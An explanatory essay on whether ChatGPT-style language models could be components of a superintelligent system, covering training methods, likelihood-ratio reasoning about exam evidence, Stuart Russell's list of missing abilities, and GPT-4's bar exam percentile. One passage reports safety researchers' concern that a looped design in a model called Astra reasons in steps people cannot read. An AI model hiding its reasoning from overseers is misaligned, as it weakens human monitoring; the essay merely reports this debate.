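# Could ChatGPT-Style Language Models Be Parts of a Superintelligent System? What Exams, Prose and Other Evidence Show

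## Language models, superintelligence, and what makes evidence weak

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes text and predicts what comes next. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let people use such a model through a chat window. Within months people were asking whether these programs were a step towards machines more intelligent than any person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN (2023) that they were one piece of a jigsaw puzzle, though nobody yet knew how it fitted with the others. Much of the early evidence came from exam results and good prose, and its strength depends partly on how developers make the models.

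### How developers make a ChatGPT-style model

Language models are first trained to predict the next word. The simplest model counts pairs of words: after "happy", "birthday" is far more common than "under". *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), a statement to the US Senate, describes how the text improves as models take in more context. A model that counts pairs writes text that barely looks like English. One that uses the three preceding words gets the grammar roughly right but doesn't stay on topic. ChatGPT 3.5 took in about 3,000 preceding words and had 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters.

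Developers train a network to predict the next word because almost no 3,000-word sequence occurs twice, so they can't estimate the probabilities by counting. They show the network a passage, compare its prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjust its parameters to make that word slightly more probable. They repeat this over hundreds of billions of words. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

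A model at this stage continues text, so if given a question, it may well produce five more questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on conversations written by paid workers and then on people's ratings of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) published OpenAI's procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote good example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked several of the model's answers to each of another 33,000. A separate network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. OpenAI then adjusted the language model to score higher with the reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

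The effect was large and was not due to model size. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this training to those of GPT-3, which has the same basic design and 175 billion parameters but lacked the training. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. But the reward model predicts whether a rater will like an answer, so developers are training directly for agreeable, well-organised prose. A reader can therefore infer less from such prose when a model produces it than when it appears in a stranger's letter.

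In 2024 developers began to make heavy use of another kind of reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve those steps. On the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics exam for the strongest high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. Two months later *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and a simple rule that gives a fixed reward if a program can verify that the answer is correct, and zero otherwise. The rule works when a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests, but *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that a long proof in ordinary prose is harder to score this way.

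In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek started with a model trained only to predict text. They skipped the usual training on human-written examples and rewarded the model for correct final answers in a set format, without scoring its reasoning. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

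The resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, in further stages that included general writing and human preferences. R1 had a win rate of 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of which answers users prefer, against 24.7% for R1-Zero. On AIME, R1 scored 79.8% and R1-Zero 77.9%. At least in this pair of models, the ability to please readers was largely separate from the ability to solve competition problems.

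The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers now often use rewards of this kind. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report found that improvements in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training. The phrase "just a next-word predictor" accurately describes how a current model produces text, but it is out of date as a description of how the model was trained.

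### How far superintelligence lies beyond general-purpose AI

In a conversation with CNN, Russell defined general-purpose AI roughly as a system that can quickly learn to perform well in any task where human intellect is relevant. The ability to learn is the demanding requirement, so a system with a thousand fixed skills that couldn't learn another would not qualify.

The usual abbreviation is AGI, for artificial general intelligence, but other people use it for different thresholds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses it for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains; by its scoring, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. OpenAI's charter has an economic definition,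 which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) criticises for leaving open which tasks qualify. A claim that AGI has arrived may therefore be true by one of these definitions and false by Russell's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A superintelligent system therefore needs both very high performance and a very wide range. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it only plays the board game Go, though it does so better than any person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarizes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, which grades how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do.

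Genewein and colleagues roughly equate AGI with one ordinary person. Their superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would take a year or less. Even ten thousand experts would put in 100,000 person-years of skilled work over that decade.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, define an intermediate level. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, they call an AI "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, even if only mildly, and "superintelligent" only if even groups of people cannot compete with it in any practically important domain.

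An exam sits near the bottom of this scale because it compares a system with one candidate in one subject. AI systems have since gone well beyond exams in some areas. Genewein and colleagues list, among other feats, a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Few individuals could do either, but superintelligence requires outperforming whole groups of experts in nearly every field.

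### Three claims that people run together

Suppose two people disagree about whether ChatGPT is "on the path" to superintelligence. They may not be disagreeing about the same thing.

One of them may mean the component claim, that a language model could be one working part of a superintelligent system. AlphaGo is a small-scale example. As Russell explained to the Senate, it is a traditional game-playing program that explores a tree of possible moves, using neural networks to decide which branches to explore and to judge how good a position looks. Neither job alone amounts to playing Go, but the program depends on both. Even a cooling fan is a working part of a computer, so the component claim is interesting only if the language model does some of the thinking, work for which the builders would otherwise need a different part.

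The other person may have in mind the whole-system claim, which is that a language model with the same basic design but more parameters, data and computing power would be superintelligent by itself. If that is true, the component claim is true too, but the component claim could be true even if the whole-system claim is false. For example, one route to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues discuss is a very large collective of AI agents, in which no single member needs to be close to superintelligent. People still disagree about whether scale alone would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think what is missing could be a little more scale, one new algorithm or four, and say that nobody knows.

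The evidence claim is that exam scores and good prose only weakly support either of the other two claims. It concerns what observers can infer, so it could be true even if a scaled-up language model one day turns out to be superintelligent.

### Weighing a result by its rivals

"Weak" can have an exact meaning here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets out the standard rule. A result supports one hypothesis over another if the result is more probable under the first, and the strength of the support is the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into a change of belief:

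odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A ratio near 1 leaves the odds about where they were.

The numbers in this example and the variations that follow are invented. Of 1,000 AI systems, 200 have general ability and the other 800 rely on recall, meaning that they reproduce or recombine text from their training. A system picked at random therefore has a 20% chance of having general ability. All 1,000 take a professional exam, which systems with general ability pass 95% of the time and systems that rely on recall pass 80% of the time. So 190 of the first group and 640 of the second pass. Of these 830 systems, 190 have general ability, or about 23%. The likelihood ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, so an impressive-looking pass raises the probability that a system has general ability by only about three percentage points.

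If the exam is replaced with a task on which recall is almost no help, systems with general ability might succeed 50% of the time and the others 2% of the time. That gives 100 successes from the first group and 16 from the second, so a system that succeeds has about an 86% probability of having general ability. Although half of the capable systems fail this task, success at it is far better evidence than passing the exam, which nearly all of them did, because capable systems are 25 times as likely as the others to succeed. A result's probability under the favoured hypothesis is very little help in judging between hypotheses without its probability under the rival.

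The exam pass raised the belief, so it isn't evidence against general ability. A fail would have changed the belief more, lowering it from 20% to about 6%, because 10 systems from the first group fail, compared with 160 from the second.

The worry that recall could get a system through an exam as often as 80% of the time is smaller for human candidates. Examiners can infer a good deal about a person from a narrow test because human abilities tend to occur together. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes the psychological theory behind this, in which reasoning, working memory, processing speed and other capabilities correlate closely enough for most psychologists to model a general factor behind them. He calls it a "non-trivial assumption" that the same correlations exist in a language model.

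Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items that researchers use to score and compare systems. Of these, 38.2% reused material from human exams or other existing sources. Reuse raises the risk of contamination, meaning that the test items, or close copies, may already be in the training data. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity. Researchers nevertheless often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis. By contrast, when OpenAI's o1 outscored experts with PhDs on a set of science questions, the company added that this did not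 make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects.

Further exam passes add little evidence because the results are not independent. If they were, ten passes with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 each would raise the belief from 20% to about 58%. But a system that has passed nine exams because of what it read in training will very probably pass the tenth, so the tenth pass adds almost nothing.

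The choice of alternative can also change the ratio greatly. If the alternative is a program that strings stock phrases together and would pass the same exam 1% of the time, a pass raises the belief from 20% to 96%, so exams are excellent evidence against that alternative. The task that recall could not solve can become weak evidence if the alternative is a narrow skill, built up by rewarding the model on thousands of problems of the same type. If such a model would succeed 40% of the time, success raises the belief only to about 24%. Recall was the obvious alternative for the ChatGPT of 2022. For models trained since 2024 on problems with checkable answers, intensive practice is an alternative as well, and a brand-new problem rules out memory of the answer but not practice on its type.

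Any ratio of these probabilities is a judgement, because no theory of general ability gives an exact chance of passing an exam. Some statisticians, the likelihoodists, accept such ratios only where the hypotheses themselves determine the probabilities, and classical statisticians reject the rule altogether, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. An estimated ratio can still show where people disagree. Two readers of the same score may disagree only because one thinks recall would have produced it 80% of the time and the other thinks 5%.

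The ratio also depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a language model proposes proofs, a separate program rejects the wrong ones, and together they solve a problem no person could. This would be very unlikely if the language model were useless as a component, so it would be strong evidence for the component claim. It would be much weaker evidence for the whole-system claim, because the checking program did part of the work.

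## Stuart Russell's 2023 claim and his list of missing abilities

*AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’* (Freeman, 2023), a British newspaper story, introduced many readers to Russell's warning to The Times that a system similar to ChatGPT could form part of a superintelligent machine that nobody could control. The story mentioned in passing that ChatGPT had passed exams and could compose prose, but Russell gave different reasons in his interviews and Senate testimony that year. He thought good prose made the question harder to answer.

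### A page torn from a book

Russell told CNN that a paragraph read aloud from a sheet of paper sounds intelligent because an intelligent person wrote it, and that anyone who concludes the paper is intelligent is confused. He made the same comparison to the Senate, using a page torn from a book. He said language models clearly do more than paper does, but nobody could tell where they lie between the page and a person.

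The page displays good prose but has no intelligence, so good prose alone can't tell a reader which end of the range a system is near. Russell also thought people can't help seeing a mind behind elegant, grammatical text, and he knew of no way to remove that effect and judge how much intelligence was left. His testimony adds a difficulty specific to language models. They have absorbed thousands of times more text than any person, so an answer that looks original may be a blend of existing answers from similar sources.

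Unlike a page, a language model can respond to a request, and Russell gave an example. He told the World Economic Forum in 2023 about a model that had retold Cinderella in 26 words, each beginning with the next letter of the alphabet. The model took a second or two. He thought most people would find the task impossible and the rest would need hours.

Russell called himself mostly sceptical of language models as a route to real intelligence, but he told CNN that enough was going on in them to convince him they were a piece of the puzzle. He said the shape of that piece was unknown because nobody understood how the models worked inside. In his testimony, he said they were "probably" a component, but he was firmer that they were not general-purpose AI in themselves.

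### What the models of 2023 lacked

Russell gave the senators several reasons for that last judgement, in July 2023:

- A model had no memory except the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. That made it unsuited to an extended existence.
- It couldn't deliberate for long before answering, because it produced its output after passing the input through a fixed number of layers.
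- It had difficulty devising complex plans.
- It still couldn't add long numbers correctly, despite millions of sums and hundreds of full explanations in its training data.
- Nobody had even the beginning of an idea how a language model could match a feat like LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from over a billion light years away.

He also named three conceptual breakthroughs that general-purpose AI still needed. The first was a design that guarantees a system a consistent world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. The second was a truly cumulative way of learning and discovering. The third was a way to plan and manage activity over long periods. He said core ideas existed for each, mostly from outside deep learning, but they did not yet form a whole.

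The fixed number of layers is the most precise item on either list. Researchers have since worked out what it prevents a model from doing and how a model can work around this limit.

### How written steps lift the fixed-layer limit

ChatGPT and similar models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel and passes its results to the next layer. In a model with 100 layers, information goes through at most 100 rounds of processing before the model produces its next token. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't increase the number of layers.

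Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured the same limit in finer units. They counted the simple operations in the longest chain where each operation depends on the result of the one before. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, this chain is at most 11,662 operations long for one pass through the network with the longest input the model accepts. Doubling the input length adds only 20 operations.

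Some tasks don't suffer from this at all, because a network can do their parts side by side. Others are stubbornly sequential. Imagine five cups in a row and a long list of rearrangements to carry out in order, with the question of where each cup ends up. A model can get through such a list if it writes down its progress (the numbers here are round ones):

1. The model reads the question, passes it through its 100 layers and writes a token that records part of an intermediate result.
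2. The program that runs the model adds the token to the text and feeds it in at the bottom layer. A result that existed only at the top of the stack is now available at the bottom.
3. The next pass starts from that result and carries it through another 100 layers.
4. After 10,000 tokens the model has made 10,000 passes, so a chain of dependent steps can run through 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 layers.

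A model would reach the maximum of a million only if every token depended on the one before, but much of a real chain of reasoning consists of connecting words and repetition. Each token also carries little information, and the top layers can pass their results back to the bottom layers only through the choice of token.

Theorists have worked out roughly how many steps a model needs to write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but add real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the length. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem a logic circuit with T gates can. Both results concern what some suitably built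 transformer could do, so they leave open whether the models developers train use their written steps this way.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested that with a mathematical version of the cup problem, which has 60 possible answers. When the list of rearrangements is long, a model that answers in a fixed number of passes can only guess. They trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased these notes before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without notes solved short lists, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones, and extra layers only raised the length at which this happened.

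The same researchers then took open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and erased their written reasoning on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. The mathematics result is the weaker of the two, because nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems in a single pass, and a model that has learned to rely on written reasoning may do worse without it than one that never had any. Both results show that the written reasoning helps the model reach its answer, but not that it accurately describes how the model does so.

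OpenAI has also started to address the limit by changing the network itself. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that part of the Astra model uses a looped design, in which the same layers process the information more than once. A block of 60 layers that runs twice does as much sequential work as 120 layers. Safety researchers objected because steps inside a loop leave no text for people to read. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

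So far most of the extra depth has come from models writing out steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that the depth of a single pass has grown only slowly in models with published designs. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's single-pass depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Russell's description of a single pass is therefore still accurate for most models, but his conclusion that a model can't deliberate no longer follows. Even in 2023 it held only for a model that answered at once, since users could already ask for written steps. Later training made thousands of steps useful.

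Russell now describes the change in similar terms. In *TI pioneer*, a late-2026 interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he explained that a reasoning model does more work because it thinks before it replies. He said some questions are too hard to answer in half a millisecond, just as some chess moves take effort.

### Long addition

Leading models of 2025 still could not add long numbers reliably, although addition would seem the easiest of Russell's complaints to fix. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google asked each model to add two random numbers and write just the answer, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most of the models they tested already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Language models from OpenAI and Google had by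 then won medals in international mathematics competitions.

Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or from carrying wrongly where a column added up to exactly 9 or 10. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. The carrying errors seemed to be independent of one another. If a model has probability p of a carrying error in each such column, it gets n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n, so a 1% error rate per column would lead to wrong answers on about 18% of sums with 20 such columns.

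Language models avoid most arithmetic errors when they write out their steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that, in tests that scored the first 15 significant digits, GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions right at its maximum reasoning setting and 76.6% at its minimum. For multiplication, the figures were 97.8% and 14.2%. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro also did far better when it could write and run a short program, and that its remaining errors came from not running one or from miscopying the result.

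Few people could add two 100-digit numbers without paper, so failure at this without written steps is a poor argument against a model. Russell's real complaint was that the models didn't generalise, whereas a child who has understood carrying can apply it to numbers of any length. The error patterns suggest that the models had learned something like the procedure but carried it out unreliably, which is a smaller fault than the one he described. But Bie and colleagues say that although developers can probably repair arithmetic, finding and fixing such weaknesses one at a time doesn't look like a way to build a reliable general-purpose system.

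### Memory, and learning from experience

Developers have supplied memory mostly by adding software around the model. An agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools, can save notes as text and read them later. When its context window fills, the program running it can replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The model still works only from the text in front of it, as Russell said, but that text can now include a record of what it did last week.

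The effect can be large. ARC-AGI-3 tests an agent by putting it into an unfamiliar game without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same Astra model scored 62.7% when the testers removed its reasoning after every move and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning.

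Keeping notes is different from learning, however. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters (its weights) when training ends, so a conversation changes only the text the model sees. *Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much an agent can improve anyway. Without memory, an agent built on the model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts at 97 tasks. Its success rate rose to 10.3% with a store of its own experience, 17.0% with a store of instruction, and 28.9% with a store built by a different model, Sonnet.

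Those are real gains made without changing any weights, and the Sonnet result shows that one model can use another's notes. Reliability improved much less. Without any memory, the agent solved about 3% of the tasks in all four attempts, and neither its own experience nor the instruction changed that figure. It also lost some of its gains, keeping 88% of the solutions it had found when it used experience but only 65% when it used instruction.

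The alternative is to keep changing the model's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared this with methods that change only the prompt or compress the context, using tasks in which facts went out of date and new subjects arrived over time. No method suited every kind of change. Continued reinforcement learning handled updated facts best but was sensitive to errors in the reward. Compression saved effort but did little to help the model learn new tasks.

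A neural network that keeps training can lose old skills as it learns new ones, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of work since 2020, treats the move from one-off training to continually evolving knowledge as the field's central problem. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

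There is thus a fairly good workaround for the memory problem Russell described. His demand for cumulative learning has not yet been met, which matters because his definition of general-purpose AI requires a system to learn new tasks quickly. A system that learns a job by reading its own notes might satisfy that definition if the notes worked well enough, but a success rate of 17% is still too low.

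### Plans, world models and LIGO

Russell blamed poor planning partly on the models' fixed number of layers, and complexity theory offers some support for this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits cannot solve one standard form of planning, in which an agent chooses a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Writing out intermediate steps removes that obstacle, but a model with enough depth can still plan badly.

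In his World Economic Forum interview, Russell also said people were trying to make models better at planning by coupling a model to another copy of itself, or by using the conversation as a running description of the plan. Agents now do both, and the length of task they can finish has grown quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, as 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow, Astra scored 41.4%, according to Business Standard. Planning over minutes and hours has improved a great deal since 2023, but these tests provide little evidence about whether models can manage a project for a year.

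World models are harder to judge, partly because Russell's evidence was thin, as he admitted. He told the senators that ChatGPT had said an elephant was bigger than a cat and then that neither was bigger than the other. He told CNN about chess games in which a model plays sensibly until about move 18, when the position no longer resembles anything in its training data, and then makes a nonsensical move. He suggested that the models may be hallucinating all the time and usually happen to agree with the data.

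Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is hard to reconcile with that suggestion. A system with no usable picture of how a game works would be unlikely to finish unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical human tester, as Astra did on 96% of the levels. Some of that picture was evidently in the reasoning it kept between moves, because its score dropped so far without that reasoning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, adds that these games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Russell also wanted a design that *necessarily* produces a consistent world model. A high score can't guarantee that, however many games it covers, so by his standard the item is still open.

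Building LIGO is an odd entry on a list of things that separate language models from general-purpose AI, because no single person could have done it either. It took a large organisation that drew on centuries of physics, so a system could meet Russell's definition of general-purpose AI without being able to match it. That makes it closer to a test of superintelligence, which involves outperforming whole groups of experts. Recent AI proofs, such as the one about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, are major discoveries, but a proof doesn't require anyone to design an instrument, build it and spend years getting it to work. A feat like LIGO is still beyond AI, but the complaint that nobody has even the beginning of an idea how to get there is now dated. Google DeepMind's report on superintelligence at least sketches one idea, a very large collective of AI agents.

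### Training circuits or learning programs

Progress since 2023 has not persuaded Russell that larger language models will lead to AGI. In December 2025 he told Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that language models "may have reached pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up the high-quality text. Two months later, in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he said he had never accepted the argument that larger models and more computing power would produce real intelligence. Sinha reports in *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed* that Russell put the chance that the present push for AGI will fail because of technical limitations at about 75%.

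In the same interview with Sinha, Russell gave the models more credit than he had in 2023. He said GPT-4 could reason about things that clearly were not in its training data. This was a considerable shift from his image of the torn page. In his testimony, he had left open whether apparently original answers were only blends of old ones.

His deeper objection, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, is that the field is "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits, when programs would be more expressive and would need far less data and energy. He gave ERR the history behind this view. Before general-purpose computers existed, people wired circuits together for particular calculations. Once they had computers and programming languages, they wrote programs instead. On this view, training a huge circuit is a strange step backwards.

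Long addition illustrates the difference. A program for it takes a few lines: add the two rightmost digits, carry if necessary, move one place left and repeat until no digits remain. The same lines work for numbers with five digits or five million. A circuit of fixed depth can't loop like this, so it has to handle all the positions with the layers it has, and it has to be trained on examples to do so correctly.

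Developers train circuits anyway because programs are hard to learn. Training makes small changes and keeps those that help, but a small change to a program usually stops it from working at all, so training has no small improvements to build on. Russell asks whether someone could invent a programming language robust enough for gradual improvement, and complains that almost nobody is looking for one. He compares the present with the mid-1980s, when expert systems, programs built on rules taken from human specialists, were fashionable. If everyone had given up on neural networks then, there would be no language models today.

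The argument for a wider range of research is good, but it is a weaker case against language models than it would have been in 2023, because a reasoning model is no longer just a circuit. It runs a circuit in a loop for as long as the problem requires, and it can write and run an ordinary program, as Gemini did with its sums. Russell's point about inefficient learning still holds, since training a model takes vastly more text than a person ever reads. But he also told Hindustan Times that the flexibility of language models is unprecedented in the history of AI, and a system that learned programs would have to match that flexibility.

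### Which of his statements could have failed

Much of what Russell said in 2023 described the models of the time, so later models can't prove it wrong. He also expected this description to become outdated. He warned the senators against complacency because many groups were looking for ways around the weaknesses, and he mentioned Auto-GPT, an early program that let GPT-4 carry out multi-step activities without waiting for a person. His expectation has held up very well, as written reasoning, stored notes and code have all made the weaknesses on his list less serious.

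The puzzle-piece claim is much harder to refute because it sets no date and doesn't define the piece precisely. It would look wrong if someone built general-purpose AI without a language model, or if the leading systems stopped using them. Neither has happened, and Astra, the OpenAI model in the debate over AGI, is a language model with additions. These facts modestly support Russell's claim.

Russell made a riskier claim when he said that more data and computing power were unlikely *by themselves* to lead to AGI. Nobody has cleanly tested the effect of scale alone, because developers also rewarded correct answers and added tools and memory as they scaled up their models. The need for those additions fits Russell's view, but a defender of language models can answer that the additions were fairly simple and left most of the design unchanged.

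His claim about missing breakthroughs is the hardest to score, because it requires some agreement in advance about what counts as one. He said in 2023 that general-purpose AI needed "several" and in 2026 that it was "several major breakthroughs away". In the count he gave Sinha, the one major step since ChatGPT was GPT-4, which came out four months before his Senate testimony. By that count, the only advance between the two statements was a "half-step", agents that can act in the world. If training models to reason was a breakthrough, fewer should be missing now, and if it wasn't, models have made a lot of progress on planning without one.

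Russell's remark about a plateau came later and held up worst. Nine months after that interview, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Russell had said "may", and he could still be right that little more can be gained from ordinary text, but the remark was wrong as a forecast of what systems built on language models would soon be able to do.

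## GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure, and it became one of the best-known claims about the model. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but its bar exam result is still useful because other researchers have checked much of it, including how the essays were graded and which test-takers OpenAI compared the model with.

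Most American states require would-be lawyers to pass a bar exam, normally after seven years of higher education. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share, takes 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions on seven legal subjects. The rest come from six essays and two longer writing tasks, in which candidates receive a file of materials and draft a document such as a legal memo. A score of 266 is enough to pass in New York, and 270 is enough in the vast majority of states that use the exam.

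In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68% for the average human candidate, 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT and 25% for guessing. It did best on contracts (88.1%) and fell below the human average on torts and constitutional law. The researchers gave its written answers an average mark of 4.2 out of 6, which brought its total score to about 297. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a total of 298, at about the 90th percentile.

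### The candidates behind the 90th percentile

A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it means little unless the reader knows which group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which group OpenAI had used for GPT-4's bar exam percentile. OpenAI listed its sources for the percentiles on other exams but not for this one, and the body that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles. The closest he found to a source was a footnote in an early draft of the Katz study, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts online came from Illinois, which used to publish them for its own, similar exam. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart, while GPT-4's score is at about the 68th on the July 2018 chart.

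The two charts differ because different people take the exam in February and July. Most candidates first take it in July, and many of those who fail try again the following February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same score ranks much higher in February.

Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeaters. Nobody publishes the full range of scores for first-timers alone, so Martínez estimated it. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, which he took from official figures. He then worked out the standard deviation σ, the usual measure of spread, from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate:

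σ = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the failing share of candidates falls. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation, σ, of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

Many of those first-timers never become lawyers, because they fail. Of every 1,000 people on this curve, about 310 score below 270 and about 620 score below 298. If the 310 who failed are left out, 690 remain, and 310 of them scored lower than GPT-4. That is 45%, so among people who passed, the model was slightly below the middle. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its results give 45%.)

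| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

In the table of Martínez's approximate percentiles, the lower two rows depend on his assumptions, but the July row comes from a published chart. On that chart, 37% of candidates are below 270 and 68% are below GPT-4's score, so the same subtraction puts the model at about the 49th percentile of those who passed. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the bell curve.

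The 15th percentile for the written half is a rougher figure. GPT-4 scored 158 on multiple choice and 140 on the writing, which is below the first-timers' average of 143.8. Martínez estimated its rank among successful candidates by treating 135, half the usual pass mark, as a cut-off for each half of the exam. Few people score between 135 and 140, so GPT-4 ranks very low among those above the cut-off. But real candidates can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers, as GPT-4 did, so some who passed must have scored under 135 on the writing. Martínez acknowledged that the assumption was implausible but expected the errors on the two halves to balance out.

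The mark of 140 is also less certain than the multiple-choice score. Official graders are trained, use a detailed rubric for each question, and first mark 30 sample essays to make sure they agree. Katz and colleagues are experienced lawyers, but they reported no rubric and compared the model's answers with "good" answers released by the state of Maryland. The marks those answers received are unknown. Katz and colleagues also sent samples to independent lawyers who didn't know the source, and those lawyers gave the same marks or higher. Martínez calculated that if the true written score were nine points lower, it would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers.

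He confirmed the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% correct over 50 trials. The wording of the instructions affected the score. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and a detailed format. Among first-time test takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on this part of the exam.

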